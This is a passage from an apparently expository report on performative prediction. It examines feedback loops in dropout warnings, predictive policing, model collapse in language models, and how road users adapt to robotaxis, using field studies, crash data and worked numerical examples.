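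If the 4.8-point effect is real and applies to every pupil labelled high-risk, it would raise the state's graduation rate by only about half a percentage point compared with labelling those pupils moderate-risk. The increase would be 1.3 points at the top of the confidence interval, and feedback this weak would hardly affect retraining.

Any feedback would also take years to appear. A new model was trained each year on the five most recent eighth-grade cohorts whose graduation results were known, so the 2020–21 model used data on pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The earliest available scores are from 2013–14, and pupils who received them could first influence a new model in 2018–19, only a few years before the system closed. A full round of the theory's feedback loop therefore took about five years.

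Lower prediction error, the theory's usual goal, mattered little here. Perdomo and colleagues compared a model that used only facts about schools and districts with one that also used pupils' own records. Of the 11% of pupils ranked lowest by the first model, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of those ranked lowest by the second. The second model was more accurate, but if help raises the graduation rate by five percentage points in either group, the number of extra graduates is the same. This assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which can't be confirmed from the data.

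### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will occur, and police commanders send patrols there. The software learns from recorded crime, which patrols can change in two ways. Officers discover offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which raises recorded crime but not actual crime. Their presence may also deter offenders, which lowers both.

The two effects can cancel out in police records. Suppose a district has 100 offences a month and the police record 20 of them. After patrols increase, offences fall to 50 and the police record 40% of them, which is again 20. The records used to train a model would show no change, although crime had halved. Detecting the fall requires a measure that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime.

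*To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national survey. Estimated use was spread widely across the city, while recorded crime was concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, mostly poor and non-white. Lum and Isaac ran a published algorithm from the company PredPol on the police records, and it would have sent patrols back to the same neighbourhoods. When they assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts for those places rose further. The crime records were real, but no police patrols followed these forecasts.

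*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, by Ensign and colleagues (2018), explains mathematically why such a loop doesn't correct itself. In their model, an urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each district. The police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and, if they find a crime, add another ball of that colour. If one district has even slightly more crime, its share of patrols approaches 100%.

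In a simpler hypothetical version, the police divide their patrols each month in proportion to the crimes that patrols discovered the month before. District A has 10% more crime than district B, and the patrols start evenly split. The ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B grows by 10% each month. After two years, A gets 91% of the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

If both districts have the same amount of crime, any initial split of patrols lasts forever. A 60:40 split of patrols produces a 60:40 split of discovered crime, which seems to justify it. Every split is performatively stable, so a match between forecasts and records is no evidence that the forecasts match the actual crime. The original convergence theorem doesn't apply, because retraining never brings two different splits closer together.

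Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the discoveries from districts that get more patrols. In their urn model, this makes the split of patrols approach the true split of crime. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the records without a patrol. But they introduce a different bias if people in some districts are less willing to call the police.

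*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, provides field evidence about racial bias in arrests, not about feedback. It analyses a randomized trial in Los Angeles in which an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found the predictive policing company PredPol, though the random assignment makes this conflict of interest less of a concern.

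The trial compared an algorithm with analysts who may have been following the same biased records, so it can't show whether either was biased relative to actual crime. It also didn't measure how patrols changed later forecasts. The trial covered burglary and car crime, which victims often report. Lum and Isaac studied drug offences, which police usually find only by looking for them, so the recording loop should be stronger for those offences.

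### Language models trained on model-written text

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. People then use the model to write, and some of that writing ends up in the training data of later models. The model's output is itself the new data, whereas in hospitals, schools and policing somebody has to act on a prediction before the data change.

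In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) counted words in the abstracts of millions of biomedical papers. After the release of ChatGPT, words such as "delves" became far more common than expected from earlier trends. They estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. This is field evidence for the first half of this loop, in which deployed models change the text, but the study did not measure how that change affects models later trained on it.

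In a laboratory experiment reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation. Rare events disappeared first, because a finite sample of text often leaves them out and the next model then can't learn them. They call this process model collapse. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

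In reply, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse isn't inevitable if new data accumulates alongside the old instead of replacing it. They proved this for linear regression and found the same pattern in small models of language, images and molecules.

Even a "model" that is a single average shows why. Suppose each generation estimates the average from a sample of fixed size, and the next generation's data are random draws around that estimate. Every new sample adds its own error. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first estimate's.

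| Data used in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 10 | 100 |
| 90% latest output, 10% new human data | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| All data so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

If the operator replaces all the data each round, nothing corrects the estimate, so the errors add up. Every possible average is stable apart from sampling error, as every split of patrols was when the two districts had equal crime. Adding new human data moves the estimate a little towards the truth each round, as the unaffected share of data does in Lee and Zrnic's version of the theory. If the operator keeps everything, each new sample is a smaller part of the total, and the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), the same limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove for regression. By round 100 the original data are only 1% of the total, but by then a new batch can hardly change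 the estimate.

By 2025 much of the dispute was about what counts as collapse. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in the literature and argued that the most alarming forecasts assume that developers throw away their old data, which they have no reason to do. But *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), proves for a type of regression that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

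These results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error need not grow without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues show that it may stop falling, which is still a serious problem for a developer who expects more data to produce a better model. *Collapse or Thrive?* by Kazdan and colleagues (2024) reports an intermediate result, in which performance declines slowly if data accumulate but each model can train on only a fixed amount of them.

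It is unclear how much of this applies to large commercial models. Their developers filter web text, and people tend to publish the outputs they like and correct some mistakes. Developers also deliberately train on synthetic text, often after checking it, for example by running generated code. These checks add information that the generating model did not have, and the simplest models of collapse leave this out.

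Researchers estimated people's response to a deployed model's predictions in only one of the four uses, the one in Wisconsin. That estimate covers the response to a change of label near a cut-off, not the theory's ε.

| Use | Direction of feedback | Speed | Was sensitivity measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical risk scores | Self-negating if a high risk leads to effective treatment; self-fulfilling if staff withhold treatment | Hours for sepsis, months or years for survival | No; the loops are worked examples |
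| Wisconsin dropout warnings | Meant to be self-negating; the data are compatible with no effect | About five years from a warning to a retrained model | Partly; +4.8 points at the high-risk line, with an interval that includes zero |
| Predictive policing | Self-fulfilling in the records; self-negating if patrols deter crime | Days to months | No; the simulations assumed it |
| Language models | Errors accumulate if model-written text replaces human text; limited if old data remain | One generation of models, often months or longer | Not for deployed models; laboratory studies set the share of model-written text themselves |

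## What has been observed of road users around robotaxis

Recordings of traffic show that people behave a little differently around automated cars than around human-driven ones. Most of these recordings compare the two kinds of encounter within one period, so they don't show road-user adaptation, which is a lasting change in behaviour as people gain experience. To find adaptation, researchers have to measure the same behaviour at several dates.

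### Following and passing Waymo cars

Waymo has published more than 100,000 recordings of traffic around its cars. Each lasts 20 seconds and gives the position of every nearby vehicle ten times a second. *Sharing the Road* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) searched these recordings for cases of one vehicle following another on a highway for over 15 seconds. It found 229 cases of a human driver following a Waymo car and 1,246 of a human driver following another human driver.

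The difference between the two depended on speed. These distances come from the straight lines that Huang and colleagues fitted to the data:

| Speed of the car in front | Distance behind a Waymo car | Distance behind a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12.8 m (1.6 s) | 14.3 m (1.8 s) |
| 70 km/h | 30.8 m (1.9 s) | 30.7 m (1.8 s) |
| 110 km/h | 48.8 m (2.1 s) | 47.1 m (1.8 s) |

Drivers stayed closer to Waymo cars in slow traffic and further back in fast traffic. The difference was statistically significant below 42 km/h and above 103 km/h, but never much more than a metre or two.

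Huang and colleagues also calculated the time to collision, which is how long a following car would take to hit the car in front if neither changed speed. Above 38 km/h, this time was shorter behind Waymo cars. They suggest that drivers found it harder to anticipate when a Waymo car would speed up or slow down. When passing in the next lane, drivers left 0.78 metres more room beside a Waymo car than beside a human-driven one, but this result is based on only 37 and 26 cases.

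Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern in following distance. Drivers may be curious about the cars and feel safe getting close at low speed, and they may trust the cars less at high speed. Nobody asked the drivers, and the recordings alone can't confirm either explanation. Huang and colleagues also didn't know whether Waymo had updated its software while it was collecting the data. In terms of performative prediction, they had samples from D(θ) but didn't know whether θ, the software, had stayed the same.

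### Taking turns at stop signs

Drivers have more chance to take advantage of a cautious car at an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign and none has priority. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) studied these junctions using recordings from Waymo in six American cities and from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which had tested 20 automated cars in Palo Alto. They found about 2,600 conflicts, in which two vehicles crossed paths or merged less than ten seconds apart and at least one changed speed noticeably.

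Their simplest measure is the time between the first vehicle leaving the conflict point and the second one reaching it:

| Conflict | Human after human | Human after automated car | Automated car after human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing | 4.1 s | 3.8 s | 5.3 s |
| Waymo, merging | 4.0 s | 3.4 s | 4.7 s |
| Lyft, crossing | 4.7 s | 3.9 s | 7.4 s |
| Lyft, merging | 4.6 s | 3.3 s | 7.1 s |

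The automated cars were clearly cautious when they went second, especially Lyft's. Human drivers who went second left less time after an automated car than after another human. This difference was clear for Lyft, but for Waymo it was not significant in crossing conflicts, and in merging conflicts it depended on the statistical test. The time human drivers left also tended to vary less after an automated car. Rahmani and colleagues take this as a sign that automated cars may make traffic more uniform, but they want more data before concluding that.

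They also calculated how hard the second vehicle would have to brake to stop before the conflict point. If it is travelling at speed v and is a distance d away, the required deceleration is

v²/(2d)

and they took the highest value during the approach. On average, human drivers behind an automated car needed 0.69 to 0.89 m/s², depending on the company and the type of conflict, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 behind another human. Even the highest of these averages is gentle braking, a loss of about 3 km/h each second. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers couldn't tell whether the automated car was yielding and so slowed down late. But if an automated car is slow to clear the junction, the next driver will also be closer to it by the time it has gone, without having misread anything.

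Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that human drivers were more likely to force Lyft's cars to yield than Waymo's, because Lyft's cars needed to brake harder when they went second (0.65 against 0.39 m/s² in crossing conflicts). This is only weak evidence, since human drivers in the Lyft recordings needed to brake almost as hard (0.61 m/s²) when they went second after another human.

The order of passing also doesn't show whether people pushed in. By the study's counts, the human went first in 40% of conflicts with Waymo cars and 57% of those with Lyft cars. But the vehicle that arrives first at an all-way stop should normally go first, so a high share could just mean that people got there earlier.

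Lyft's cars drove in one Californian city and Waymo's in six cities across the country, so the surrounding drivers and the roads differed too. We therefore can't treat the two companies simply as two values of θ and attribute the difference in people's behaviour to the driving policy alone.

The automated cars' own sensors recorded both datasets, so even the encounters between two human drivers took place near an automated car. If its presence affected those drivers too, the comparison understates the automated car's influence. According to earlier work cited by Rahmani and colleagues, there are similar doubts about following distances, and drivers also differ from one another in ways the recordings don't capture.

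### Pedestrians and turning cars

Fixed cameras also record what happens when no automated car is nearby. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025) uses footage from 12 overhead cameras at four junctions with traffic lights in Washington, D.C. The data include 28 automated vehicles, all turning left across the paths of pedestrians.

Elayan and Kontar looked for pedestrians who were walking, slowed down, and then sped up again while a turning vehicle was within 15 metres. They found 23 such hesitations, nine of them in front of automated cars. In several of those nine, the pedestrian began to slow as the car entered the junction and kept slowing although the car made no sudden movement. They suggest that the car's smooth approach gave no visible sign that it would yield, whereas human drivers often slowed near the stop line. However, they also found that the automated cars generally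 began braking earlier than human drivers did, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

The pedestrians in these nine cases hesitated, which is the opposite of exploiting a cautious car. But nine cases are weak evidence, and a count of hesitations can't show whether pedestrians hesitate more often in front of automated cars unless we also know how many crossed without hesitating.

### Why a difference is not adaptation

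Rahmani and colleagues use "behavioral adaptation" for any difference between how people drive around automated cars and how they drive around human drivers. Such a difference can exist on the first day, before people have learned anything from experience with the cars. A driver who has never seen a Waymo car may follow it closely because it is moving slowly and steadily, and would do the same behind a human who drove that way. Another driver may recognise the sensors on the roof and keep back because of something he read.

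An early measurement can also understate or overstate the lasting effect, as with the week-long challenges in Kenya. Drivers may still be learning that the cars yield, or they may stop paying attention to the cars once they are used to them.

To separate these possibilities, researchers need data on the same kinds of encounter over several years. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, April 2026) states that datasets covering long-term interaction, as automated vehicles become a larger share of traffic, "currently do not exist at scale". The paper surveys simulation methods and did not systematically search for studies of road users, so it doesn't rule out smaller studies. Their judgment still matters because anyone building a simulator in which people learn would need such data.

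### Four rounds of interviews in Norway

One of the smaller studies asked about the same behaviour at several dates. In *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023) interviewed a total of 1,065 pedestrians and cyclists in the street about self-driving minibuses in two Norwegian cities. They held one round of interviews before each service began and three rounds afterwards. The minibuses began running in Kongsberg, a city of about 22,000 people, in October 2018, and on the Oslo waterfront in May 2019. They carried a steward and had a top speed below 20 km/h.

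Bjørnskau and colleagues expected people to be careful around shuttles at first. Based on game theory, they thought more people would go first after two or three months, once they had learned that a shuttle would always stop. They also thought people might later become considerate again because they were reluctant to bully a weak road user.

Oslo's cyclists changed in the way game theory suggested:

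| Oslo cyclists' answers | June 2019 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Times out of ten that they yield to the shuttle (average) | 6.65 | 4.31 |
| Share who say they never yield | 3% | 30% |
| Agreement that they often cross first because the shuttle will stop (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.16 | 3.41 |

In Kongsberg, pedestrians showed no such change, and on one question they reported yielding more often in September than in June. Cyclists there seemed to yield slightly less over time, but the change was not statistically significant.

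The Oslo result is the most direct evidence here of behaviour changing with experience, but it is weak. Only 32 cyclists answered in June and 94 in September. The two changes in the averages had p-values of 0.014 and 0.044, and with so many questions and groups compared, a result like the second could easily arise by chance. The interviewers also spoke to different people in each round. Frequent cyclists may have been less willing to wait for the shuttle, so if the September group included more of them, the average could have fallen without anyone changing their behaviour.

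The answers are also all self-reported. Bjørnskau and colleagues cite a separate analysis of video from the Oslo route, which found that pedestrians and cyclists were careful and tended to yield. Even in September, a clear majority of the Oslo cyclists agreed that one should give way to the shuttle.

People in the two places also had different chances to learn. Oslo's shuttles ran from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., so commuters could meet them regularly, while Kongsberg's ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. Both services stopped repeatedly because of weather, roadworks or technical faults, and people may have forgotten what they had learned. Politeness could also matter more to pedestrians in a small town, where passengers may recognise them, than to passing cyclists in Oslo.

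Perhaps the most important reason is that the shuttles often failed to yield when the traffic rules required it, as the Oslo videos show. Between 15% and 25% of respondents were unsure whether the shuttle would stop for them, and that share did not fall over time. Bjørnskau and colleagues conclude that people may take more advantage of automated vehicles as the vehicles get better at stopping. If so, slow and unreliable shuttles could be a poor guide to robotaxis, which people may learn to trust more.

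### What people believe about the car

Other experiments and field studies have had mixed results. Bjørnskau and colleagues cite a German study by Şahin and colleagues (2022), in which pedestrians jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles, and Chinese studies in which road users reported behaving more aggressively towards them. They also cite Kalatian and Farooq (2021), who found that pedestrians waited longer before crossing when automated vehicles were present, and a study by Vlakveld and colleagues (2020), in which cyclists reported yielding to automated cars more often.

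The findings may disagree partly because people expected different things of the vehicles. When Şahin and colleagues told participants that the automated vehicles would always yield, the participants tended to yield less themselves. Similarly, in the experiments on following distance that Rahmani and colleagues review, one group of researchers found that only drivers who believed in the technology followed automated cars more closely.

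Participants who are told that a car always yields start with a belief that might otherwise take months of encounters to form. An experiment like this can therefore suggest how people might behave if they became convinced. It can't show how long they would take to become convinced, or whether they would at all if the car sometimes failed to yield.

### Waymo's change of driving style

While people may be adapting to the cars, the companies are also changing how the cars drive. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco, where the streets get very busy.

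Ludwick's stated reason was that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, which is a point about traffic flow. A car that waits too long at a junction will hold up the traffic behind it even if everyone else is polite. The comparison of the cars to a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him is Bindley's own, and she quotes no statement from Waymo that drivers or pedestrians had been exploiting its cars.

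Residents described the new style to Bindley. A driver saw two Waymo cars change lanes at the same time in a tunnel, and a regular passenger found that the cars now passed closer to other vehicles than a human driver would. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was using a crossing, and a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. This surprised him, and he concluded that Waymo had made the programming more aggressive. These are the impressions of a few people in one area, but Schreiber's reaction shows how quickly someone can change his expectations of what the cars will do.

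A change of driving policy makes adaptation harder to detect, even with recordings from before and after. The table gives made-up figures for the share of pedestrians who step out in front of an approaching robotaxi:

| Driving policy | Pedestrians new to the cars | Pedestrians with a year's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 35% |
| Assertive | 12% | 20% |

Suppose a company starts with the cautious policy and switches to the assertive one a year later. Experience makes pedestrians bolder over the year, and the new policy then makes them more careful. The two effects cancel, so researchers who record crossings only at the start and after the switch get 20% both times and may conclude that nothing has happened. To tell the effects apart, they would need a figure from one of the other two cells, for instance from just before the switch. They would also need to know when the company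 changed its software, and Ludwick says that Waymo updates its software regularly.

### What crash records can and cannot show

Crash reports are the largest body of evidence about robotaxis on public roads. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. American companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to anyone. To make the comparison fairer, Teoh and colleagues read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

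That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 in the same urban areas. Waymo's operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to operate) didn't include interstates and freeways at the time, so Teoh and colleagues left them out of the human figures too.

In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers. This figure comes from 25 crashes, and treating them as independent events gives a rough range of about 4% to 58% lower. The human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city.

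Waymo's car was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 crashes. A common worry is that cautious cars brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it. In two-vehicle crashes, another driver rear-ended a Waymo car 13 times. That is 40% less often per mile than human drivers were rear-ended, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. There is therefore no sign that Waymo cars are rear-ended unusually often, but the data don't establish that they are rear-ended less often.

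The reports contain much less about pedestrians and cyclists. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, and three involved cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

None of this shows whether road users have adapted. If twice as many pedestrians step out in front of a Waymo car and it stops for all of them, the number of crashes stays the same. The change would show up in how often the car brakes and how long its passengers wait, which crash reports don't include.

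A change in the crash rate would also be ambiguous. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate fell from 2.44 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.41 in 2024. By then people had more experience with the cars and might have learned to predict them, but Waymo had also developed its software further and was driving more than five times as many miles there. The 2023 figure comes from only six crashes, so the drop could also be due to chance.

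In the announcement of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He adds that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, and only Waymo published enough data for the comparison.

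The data also end in December 2024, a year before the report that Waymo was making its cars more assertive, so they can't show how people have responded to that change. Even with newer data, a moderate effect would be hard to find because crashes are rare. Researchers would need about 340 million miles of driving before a 20% rise in Waymo's overall crash rate, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

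## Does the theory describe robotaxis?

A company that wanted to apply the theory to its cars would first have to decide what each term means on the street. The most natural translation is:

| In the theory | On the road |
|---|---|
| Model θ | The driving policy in one software release |
| Data point z | One encounter: how the car moved and what the other person did |
| Distribution map D(θ) | The mix of encounters once people are used to that release |
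| Repeated retraining | Fitting each release to recordings made with the one before |
| Performatively stable model | A release that refitting would leave unchanged |
| Sensitivity ε | How far the encounters shift, in the long run, per unit of change in the policy |

The distribution map is the hardest of these to pin down, because people react to a car at two very different speeds.

### Reactions within seconds and over months

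When a car nudges into a lane, the driver behind may brake. She does this within a second or two, and she needs no earlier experience of automated cars. Researchers have built this kind of reaction into planning software for a decade. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, objected to planners that predict where other drivers will go and then keep out of their way, which makes a car defensive and hard to read. Their car instead chooses its plan, a, by working out the driver's best reply, b*(a):

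b*(a) = argmax over b of R_driver(a, b)

a* = argmax over a of R_car(a, b*(a))

R_car and R_driver score how well a pair of plans serves the car and the driver, and the software infers R_driver from examples of how people drive. The car merged in front of a driver because it predicted that she would brake, and it backed up slightly at a four-way stop to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed either manoeuvre. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that also estimates a driver's style during the encounter, for example by inching forward at a junction to find out whether she will let the car through.

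Even these quick reactions can cause distribution shift. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, points out that the recordings used to train trajectory predictors contain mostly orderly traffic with little interaction, so the predictions become unreliable when the car's own plan makes someone swerve or slow down. His planner detects behaviour that departs from the training data and then allows for larger prediction errors, starting afresh in each encounter.

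Learning over months is a different process. Let h stand for people's habits, meaning how they respond to each thing a car might do, and let Enc(θ, h) be the distribution of encounters when the cars follow policy θ and people have habits h. On the day a company releases θ, people still have their old habits, and the encounters change only because the cars move differently. If people eventually settle into new habits H(θ), then

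D(θ) = Enc(θ, H(θ))

An interactive planner needs a model of Enc for people's current habits, while the distribution map also requires H. Estimating each driver's style on the spot partly makes up for not having H, because the car would detect that a driver is bolder than drivers were last year. But the estimate would not show that giving way today may make her bolder tomorrow.

The best evidence connecting the two speeds comes from *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025). Participants met an automated car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. The car used a planner of the kind that Sadigh and colleagues proposed, and it scored points for slowing the participant down without a collision. This worked at first, but by the last encounters the 45 online participants chose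 to pass the car more often, and the 10 people in a driving simulator got further along the road (p < 0.001 for both). The simulator drivers had practised without the automated car until they drove expertly, so better driving skill is unlikely to explain the change. The online participants' behaviour changed significantly except at the roundabout, perhaps because they had rarely yielded there to begin with.

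Sagheb and colleagues blame the planner's fixed model of the driver, in which merging always makes her slow down. In their alternative, the car keeps updating its estimate of how her strategy is changing. In a second driving study, with 20 participants, cars designed this way were better than cars using existing methods at keeping their influence on drivers across more than 25 encounters.

These were simulated drives with points at stake instead of injuries. Everyone in the 36-encounter study also met the same policy, so the results can't show how habits would differ under another one, which is what H(θ) describes. They do cast doubt on the simple guess that a single slope describes how drivers react to a car's caution. Sagheb and colleagues expect that drivers may grow more aggressive both around cars that always yield and around cars that repeatedly cut in. If they are right, drivers would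 push in least often at some middle level of caution.

### A game of chicken at the crossing

Strategic classification could predict people's reactions because it assumed they had something to gain. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) takes the same approach to pedestrians, using game theory. It compares crossing in front of a car to chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In a summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

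The payoffs below are made up but have the structure of chicken. The pedestrian's payoff comes first.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Two outcomes are stable. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. In both cases, neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Suppose the car has a fixed chance p of failing to stop. Stepping out is then worth (1 − p) − 100p on average, and waiting is worth −p, so the pedestrian should step out if p is below 1%. She should wait if one human driver in 50 is too distracted to stop, but step out if a robotaxi fails to stop once in 1,000 times.

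Millard-Ball predicts that in a city full of such cars, pedestrians will cross wherever they like and cyclists will ride in the middle of the lane. He expects cars to become slow enough in dense districts that some people will walk or cycle instead. A news release from UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, added that this disadvantage might hold back the adoption of automated cars. Cities could respond by putting up fences and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or by designing more streets for pedestrians. Their choice would affect how people cross, but it is not part of any company's θ.

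The prediction holds only if people know which cars are automated. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball expected a slow introduction during which pedestrians would be unsure and might wait. Today's robotaxis are easier to pick out because many carry visible sensors.

People must also believe that p is low, and they would learn this slowly from experience alone. A pedestrian would need to see about 300 cars in a row yield before she could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% fail to. Some cyclists in Oslo reported yielding less to the shuttles after only a few months. If that change was real, they probably weren't calculating in this way.

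The game resembles strategic classification in that people weigh the benefits of an action against its drawbacks, and an analyst who knew both could work out D(θ) in advance. But a pedestrian who decides to step out changes the outcome that the car predicts, whereas a loan applicant who opens extra credit cards changes her features and not whether she will repay. A pedestrian can also game the car as the applicant games the lender, by moving to the edge of the kerb just to make it slow down.

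The order of moves also differs. A lender commits to an approval threshold before applicants respond. At a crossing, whoever commits first has the advantage, and in Millard-Ball's game that is the pedestrian who has already stepped out. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of work by Sadigh and colleagues, also describes a leader and a follower, but its planners use the influence of the car's moves on the driver. Over months, people adapt to a policy the company has already released, so the company leads unless it changes the policy faster than they learn.

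If every pedestrian had the same 1% threshold, they would all change their behavior at once when the failure rate crossed it, and no finite ε would describe that jump. Differences between people smooth it out. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0% and 2%, cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise the share who step out from 50% to 75%, which is still a strong reaction to an improvement most people would never notice for themselves.

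### An invented example

The numbers in this example are also invented. Let θ be a policy's caution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let s be the share of drivers who push in front of the car once they are used to it:

s = 0.05 + 0.6θ

The developer measures s and sets the caution of the next release to 0.10 + s, so that the car is ready for the traffic it meets, with a margin. To compare releases, suppose that each one has a cost of

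(θ − 0.10 − s)² + 0.1s

The squared term grows as the car's caution moves further from the level the traffic requires. The other term measures the delay and risk added by each driver who pushes in. Refitting treats s as fixed, so it reduces the squared term to zero without accounting for the other term.

| Caution θ | Share who push in | Caution after refitting | Cost once people have adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
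| 0 | 5% | 0.15 | 0.0275 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.24 | 0.0221 |
| 0.24 | 19.4% | 0.294 | 0.0223 |
| 0.294 | 22.6% | 0.326 | 0.0237 |
| 0.375 (stable) | 27.5% | 0.375 | 0.0275 |
| 0.1875 (optimal) | 16.3% | 0.263 | 0.0219 |

The sensitivity is 0.6, and for this loss β = γ, so retraining converges. Each release is optimal for the traffic the developer has just recorded, and the last is also optimal for the traffic it produces. Yet its loss is as high as that of the policy with no caution, because more than a quarter of drivers now push in.

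A company that anticipated the reaction would substitute 0.05 + 0.6θ for s before minimizing the cost, and would choose a caution of 0.1875, half the stable value. The car would then be a little less cautious than its traffic requires, but fewer drivers would push in. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the squared term represents. If insufficient caution injures people and the company weights that term ten times as heavily, the optimum rises to about 0.36, close to the stable policy. Such a calculation could lead to a change like Waymo's more assertive style, though the company gave traffic flow as its reason.

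If people react more strongly, with a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.6, successive releases have caution levels of 0, 0.15, 0.33, 0.55 and 0.81. The next release reaches the maximum of 1, where every driver pushes in and the policy is useless for a taxi service. This policy too is stable, because neither caution nor the share of drivers who push in can rise further.

### Does the same policy always produce the same traffic?

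The example assumed that s depends only on θ, as Perdomo and colleagues require of any distribution map, but robotaxis don't meet this requirement. The people a policy drives among know it better after a year on the road than on its first day. s also depends on the size of the fleet, which isn't part of the policy but affects how often people meet a robotaxi. Someone who meets one once a month would need three years to have the 36 encounters in the study by Sagheb and colleagues, while someone who meets one every day would need about five weeks.

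The stateful setting can represent all this, and its limiting distribution for a fixed θ could serve as D(θ). But that works only if people end up with the same habits regardless of their starting habits. The game of chicken gives some reason to doubt this, because it has two outcomes that sustain themselves. Pedestrians who have learned to step out might not go back to waiting when the cars become more assertive.

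The other obstacle is that finding a good model may take impractically long when people adapt gradually and the developer has to learn from the real world. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution. To find out how serious the problem is for robotaxis, researchers would need a city where a company kept one policy until people's behaviour stopped changing, and ideally later returned to an earlier policy. But a company with a safety improvement ready to release would have good reason to refuse.

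### Several companies on the same streets

There is also usually more than one learner. If pedestrians learn how one company's cars behave and expect the same from another's, each company's data depend on both companies' policies. The multiplayer version of the theory allows for this, but its convergence theorem assumes that the companies all retrain at the same time, which competitors have no reason to do.

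A second company also changes what it pays to anticipate. Suppose that drivers in the invented example respond to the average caution of two equally large fleets:

s = 0.05 + 0.3(θ₁ + θ₂)

If both companies only retrain, they reach the same stable caution of 0.375 as before. If both anticipate the reaction, each chooses about 0.32, whereas a single company would choose 0.19. Each bears the full downside of making its own cars less cautious, but half of the effect on drivers' habits comes from the other fleet's policy. In this example, competition removes most of the benefit of anticipating the reaction, and the companies could recover it only if they coordinated or a regulator set a common standard.

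How much this matters depends on whether people carry their expectations from one brand to another. The comparison of Waymo and Lyft recordings in the previous section can't settle that, because the two companies drove among different people. A study could test it by following the same road users before and after a second company arrives in their city.

### What people can react to

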